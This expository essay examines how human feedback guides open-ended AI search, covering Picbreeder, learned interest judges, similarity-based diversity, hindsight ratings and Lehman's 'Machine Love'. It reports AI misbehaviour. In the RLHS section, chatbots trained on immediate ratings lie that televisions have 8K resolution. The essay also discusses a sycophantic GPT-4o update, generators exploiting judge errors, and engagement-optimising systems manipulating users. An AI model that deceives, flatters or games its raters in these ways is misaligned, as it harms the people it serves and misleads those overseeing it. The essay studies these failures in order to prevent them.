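People can still correct an interest signal when no automatic test exists, but the correction depends on what they are asked and when. In Milli and colleagues' audit, a simulated feed ranked by what people said they wanted contained less anger than one ranked by engagement. Other methods let people steer the search directly, retrain the judge on their ratings, or ask for their judgement only after they have seen the consequences.

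### Breeding pictures by choice

The picture-breeding site Picbreeder gave people complete control over selection. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) explains that each picture comes from a small network of mathematical functions, which takes a point's coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputs the colour at that point. The program combines and alters the networks of the pictures a user picks to produce the next 15. It also adds functions over time, so the pictures can become more complex. Anyone can "branch" from a published picture by breeding from a copy, while the original stays on the site.

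Picbreeder dealt with user fatigue by letting people branch from existing pictures. People usually breed pictures for only 10 to 20 generations in one run, which may be too few to reach anything notable. One user needed 40 generations to get a landscape from a random start, while branching from an existing landscape produced a different one in 14 generations.

Branching also meant that users didn't have to agree. Living Image, another site of the time, pooled its visitors' votes and needed 300 for each new generation. In 14 months it collected 8,346 votes and completed 25 generations. On Picbreeder, one person's choice was enough for a new generation, and by 2011 users had published over 7,000 pictures from more than 140,000 generations. A small group still did the work. Secretan and colleagues report almost 90,000 visits, but most visitors showed little interest in breeding anything.

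### Searching for the same pictures directly

In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested whether a program could find Picbreeder's pictures by aiming for them. They used the site's software but replaced the user with a formula that scored how closely each candidate matched a target picture. They ran 20 searches for each of six targets, with 150 candidates per generation and up to 30,000 generations.

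| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful searches out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

Picbreeder's users reached the skull after seeing about 1,100 pictures (74 generations of 15). Each failed automated search for it evaluated about 4.5 million. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, so a program that rewards resemblance to a skull tends to discard them. Users kept these pictures because they liked them at the time. Even the successful searches built their pictures up piece by piece, and the crescents they produced needed about 20 functions on average, compared with 7 in the original.

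The comparison favours people more than it appears to, because nobody had asked the users to produce a skull. Woolley and Stanley note that deliberately breeding one from scratch would be virtually impossible for a person. They also argue that no measure of resemblance could have rewarded the images that led to the skull, but they tested only one measure. Their results are good evidence that a distant target can be a poor guide to the intermediate steps needed to reach it, but weaker evidence that following interest leads to any particular result.

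Picbreeder also had an easier task than a research system, because a picture has served its purpose once someone enjoys it, whereas an exciting research idea may still fail.

### Open-Endedness with Human Feedback

A system that considers thousands of tasks can't wait for a person to choose each one, so it needs a learned judge. To stop such a judge from becoming unreliable under optimisation pressure, Zhang and colleagues proposed retraining it repeatedly, a method they call Open-Endedness with Human Feedback:

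1. Start with a language model that has learned a rough sense of human interest from text.
2. Use its judgements to choose tasks, or to train a generator of tasks.
3. Ask people to evaluate some of the judge's verdicts.
4. Fine-tune the judge on their answers.
5. Go back to the second step with the new judge, and repeat as often as necessary.

Zhang and colleagues left this for future work, but they suggest the extra feedback could also teach the judge about unfamiliar skills or adapt it to a particular field.

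How well human checks correct the judge depends on which verdicts people check. In the earlier example, a judge rates 10,000 problems correctly except for 100 worthless ones, which it scores highest. People who check 18 problems at random will probably see none of the worthless ones, whereas the 18 with the highest scores are all worthless. After retraining, the generator may exploit a different error in the judge, so people have to keep checking whatever now scores highest. They also need to check some low-scoring problems, or they may not notice that the judge is rejecting good ones.

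People can only correct mistakes they recognise. Most raters would probably have made the same mistake as OMNI's judge about "gather wood" and "collect wood", so retraining on their answers would have reinforced it.

### Learning which differences matter

Some of the same researchers used repeated feedback to learn a measure of difference rather than interest. MAP-Elites needs a designer to choose the features in which solutions should vary, which is hard for outputs such as pictures. In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) learn those features by asking people which of two outputs is more like a third.

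Their program describes each output by a short list of numbers, $z$. If a rater says that output 1 is more like output 2 than output 3, training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; m + D(z_1,z_2) - D(z_1,z_3)\big),$$

where $D$ is distance and $m$ is a margin that the designer sets. Suppose the margin is 1, output 2 is at a distance of 2 from output 1, and output 3 is at a distance of 2.5. The loss is 0.5, and it reaches zero once output 3 is at least 1 further away than output 2. The learned numbers then become the axes of the MAP-Elites grid. As the search finds better solutions, the program asks about those too and updates the axes.

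Ding and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm and a robot in a maze. The table gives the total quality of the solutions found across all grid cells, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| How the program got its axes | Robot arm | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers chose them | 74.8 | 42.7 |
| Similarity judgements, updated during the search | 72.5 | 42.0 |
| Similarity judgements, collected once at the start | 54.5 | 35.6 |
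| Best automatic method without judgements | 53.0 | 40.0 |

Updating the axes made a large difference, probably because the first judgements were about random, mostly poor solutions. But in these two tests, the program simulated the human raters by calculating which positions were closer together, so the judgements were always consistent and unaffected by fatigue.

For pictures, Ding and colleagues used a model trained on real people's similarity judgements. They applied the method to the image generator Stable Diffusion and compared the results with the pictures that best matched the prompt from an equal number of random attempts. In a blind study, participants preferred the new method's pictures in 58% of responses and the others in 32%. They also judged the new pictures more varied in 67% of responses, compared with 25% for the others. For a prompt about a bear in a national park, the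 axes of variation that the method learned roughly matched the size of the bear and the type of landscape.

*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that a similar method, also combined with MAP-Elites, produced solutions that were more diverse by people's standards than those of methods without feedback. In both methods, people judge only what counts as different. A separate score measures quality, so if that score is weak, worthless outputs could still fill the grid.

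### Ratings that wait for the outcome

A rater who judges advice straight after receiving it has to guess how it will turn out, and the adviser can influence that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, express this as a difference between two averages:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}[U(s)].$$

Here $U(s)$ is the benefit the person can expect if the world is in state $s$. The foresight value averages $U(s)$ over $b$, the person's beliefs after talking to the chatbot. The hindsight value averages it over $w$, the forecast of a separate model that hasn't seen the conversation. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the person too optimistic, but this doesn't change $w$.

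In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, raters see a simulated outcome before they give a rating. In the main experiment, a chatbot advised customers who wanted a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot could see the specifications. Buying nothing was worth 0 to the customer, and buying an unsuitable product was worth −1. Buying a suitable product was worth the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a suitable $1,000 television was worth 0.8 if the cheapest suitable one cost $800.

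Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from a larger language model that played the customer. When the ratings came straight after the purchase decision, they rose during training while the real benefit to the customer fell. A chatbot trained this way learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

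| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots, even though customers of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings would have been better off, on average, buying nothing.

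The shop is a favourable case, because a product either has the feature or doesn't, and the customer finds out within minutes. Si and colleagues in effect collected hindsight ratings of research ideas, but only after researchers had carried out every idea. Simulating the results would be much faster, but it would lose the protection that Liang and colleagues' method gives. A television's specifications don't depend on the chatbot's sales talk, so the forecast doesn't need to include the conversation. A forecast of how a research idea will turn out has to be based on the idea itself, so a generator could learn to write ideas that the forecasting model scores too highly.

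### Support for a person's growth

A person can also be satisfied with an outcome that does them little good. In *Machine Love*, Lehman (2023) objects to the assumption that people's choices reveal what they truly want, because that assumption rules out addiction by definition. Lehman proposes that AI systems should support people's growth instead of their engagement.

Lehman illustrates the problem with a simulated person who moves around a grid to satisfy five needs, from shelter up to self-actualisation. Each place on the grid has an attractiveness and a rate at which it satisfies a need. When an algorithm redesigned the grid to increase engagement, the person's wellbeing rose at first and then fell. The algorithm had filled the grid with attractive places that barely satisfied the need for belonging, so the person kept returning to them and had no time for higher needs. Lehman built in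 the assumption that a place can be attractive without satisfying a need well, so the simulation shows how the harm could arise but not how common it is.

The proposed alternative borrows the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm's principles of care, responsibility, respect and knowledge. Lehman tested them with a language model. To represent care, the model judged from a log of a simulated person's activities whether that person was flourishing. Its judgements were generally sensible, but it wrongly classed heavy social media users as doing badly even when they had found a supportive community there. Adding questions about people's experience, to represent responsibility and respect, let the system reliably distinguish these users from those who were doing badly.

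In that test, another language model played the people and was told whether social media was good for them. Real people may not know this, and Lehman acknowledges that people understand themselves poorly. Lehman also warns that any fixed measure of flourishing will fail if a system optimises it hard enough.

Knowledge of the user carries its own risk. In one experiment, a model inferred from simulated diaries how people behave in romantic relationships, so that it could warn them about unhealthy patterns. A system trained for approval could use the same information to identify users who are easy to influence, as Williams and colleagues' chatbots did.

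### OpenAI's aims for ChatGPT

In August 2025, three months after withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, which has much in common with Lehman's proposal. OpenAI wrote that it prioritised helping users do what they came for over time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. The company introduced reminders to take breaks during long sessions. It also planned for ChatGPT to help people think through personal decisions, such as whether to end a relationship, instead of giving them an answer.

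OpenAI still tracks one measure of engagement, whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats it as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. That inference is doubtful because sycophantic answers can also make people trust a model more.

OpenAI faced a test of these aims within days, when it launched GPT-5. Heath reports in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next* that people missed talking to GPT-4o so much that the company quickly brought it back. They may have lost something useful, or become attached to a model that flattered them. Return visits are consistent with both explanations, and we can't tell from the decision what OpenAI trains its models to do. The statement gives no figures for long-term benefit, so it is better evidence of the company's intentions than of its results.

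### Scarce ratings and conflicting judgements

People can't check everything an open-ended system produces. Sheth and colleagues suggest a hierarchy in which automatic monitors that need few resources screen every output and send the worrying ones to supervisors that need more. This saves time, but people will see errors the monitors miss only if they also check a random sample. Ding and colleagues offer a way to judge how much feedback is enough. In their robot-arm test, the search worked better when the learned measure predicted held-out similarity judgements more accurately, so a designer can keep collecting judgements until that accuracy stops improving.

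Anyone collecting feedback must also decide whose judgement counts. Averaging ratings can hide disagreement, although a pool of several judges can preserve some of it. Picbreeder avoided this decision by letting everyone follow their own branch. That works when outputs are easy to produce and one person's choice doesn't limit anyone else's. If a laboratory can afford only one of two experiments, its choice will depend on whether it asks specialists, funders or the people the research is meant to help.

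Paternalism is hardest to avoid when a person's immediate choices conflict with what seems good for them. Asking people to rate their experience in hindsight reduces the problem because they judge the outcome for themselves, but it doesn't remove it, because the system may already have changed what they value. Someone who is content after years of heavy use may be thriving, or may have lowered their expectations. Accepting their rating may reward the system for having changed them, but overruling it risks replacing their values with the designer's.
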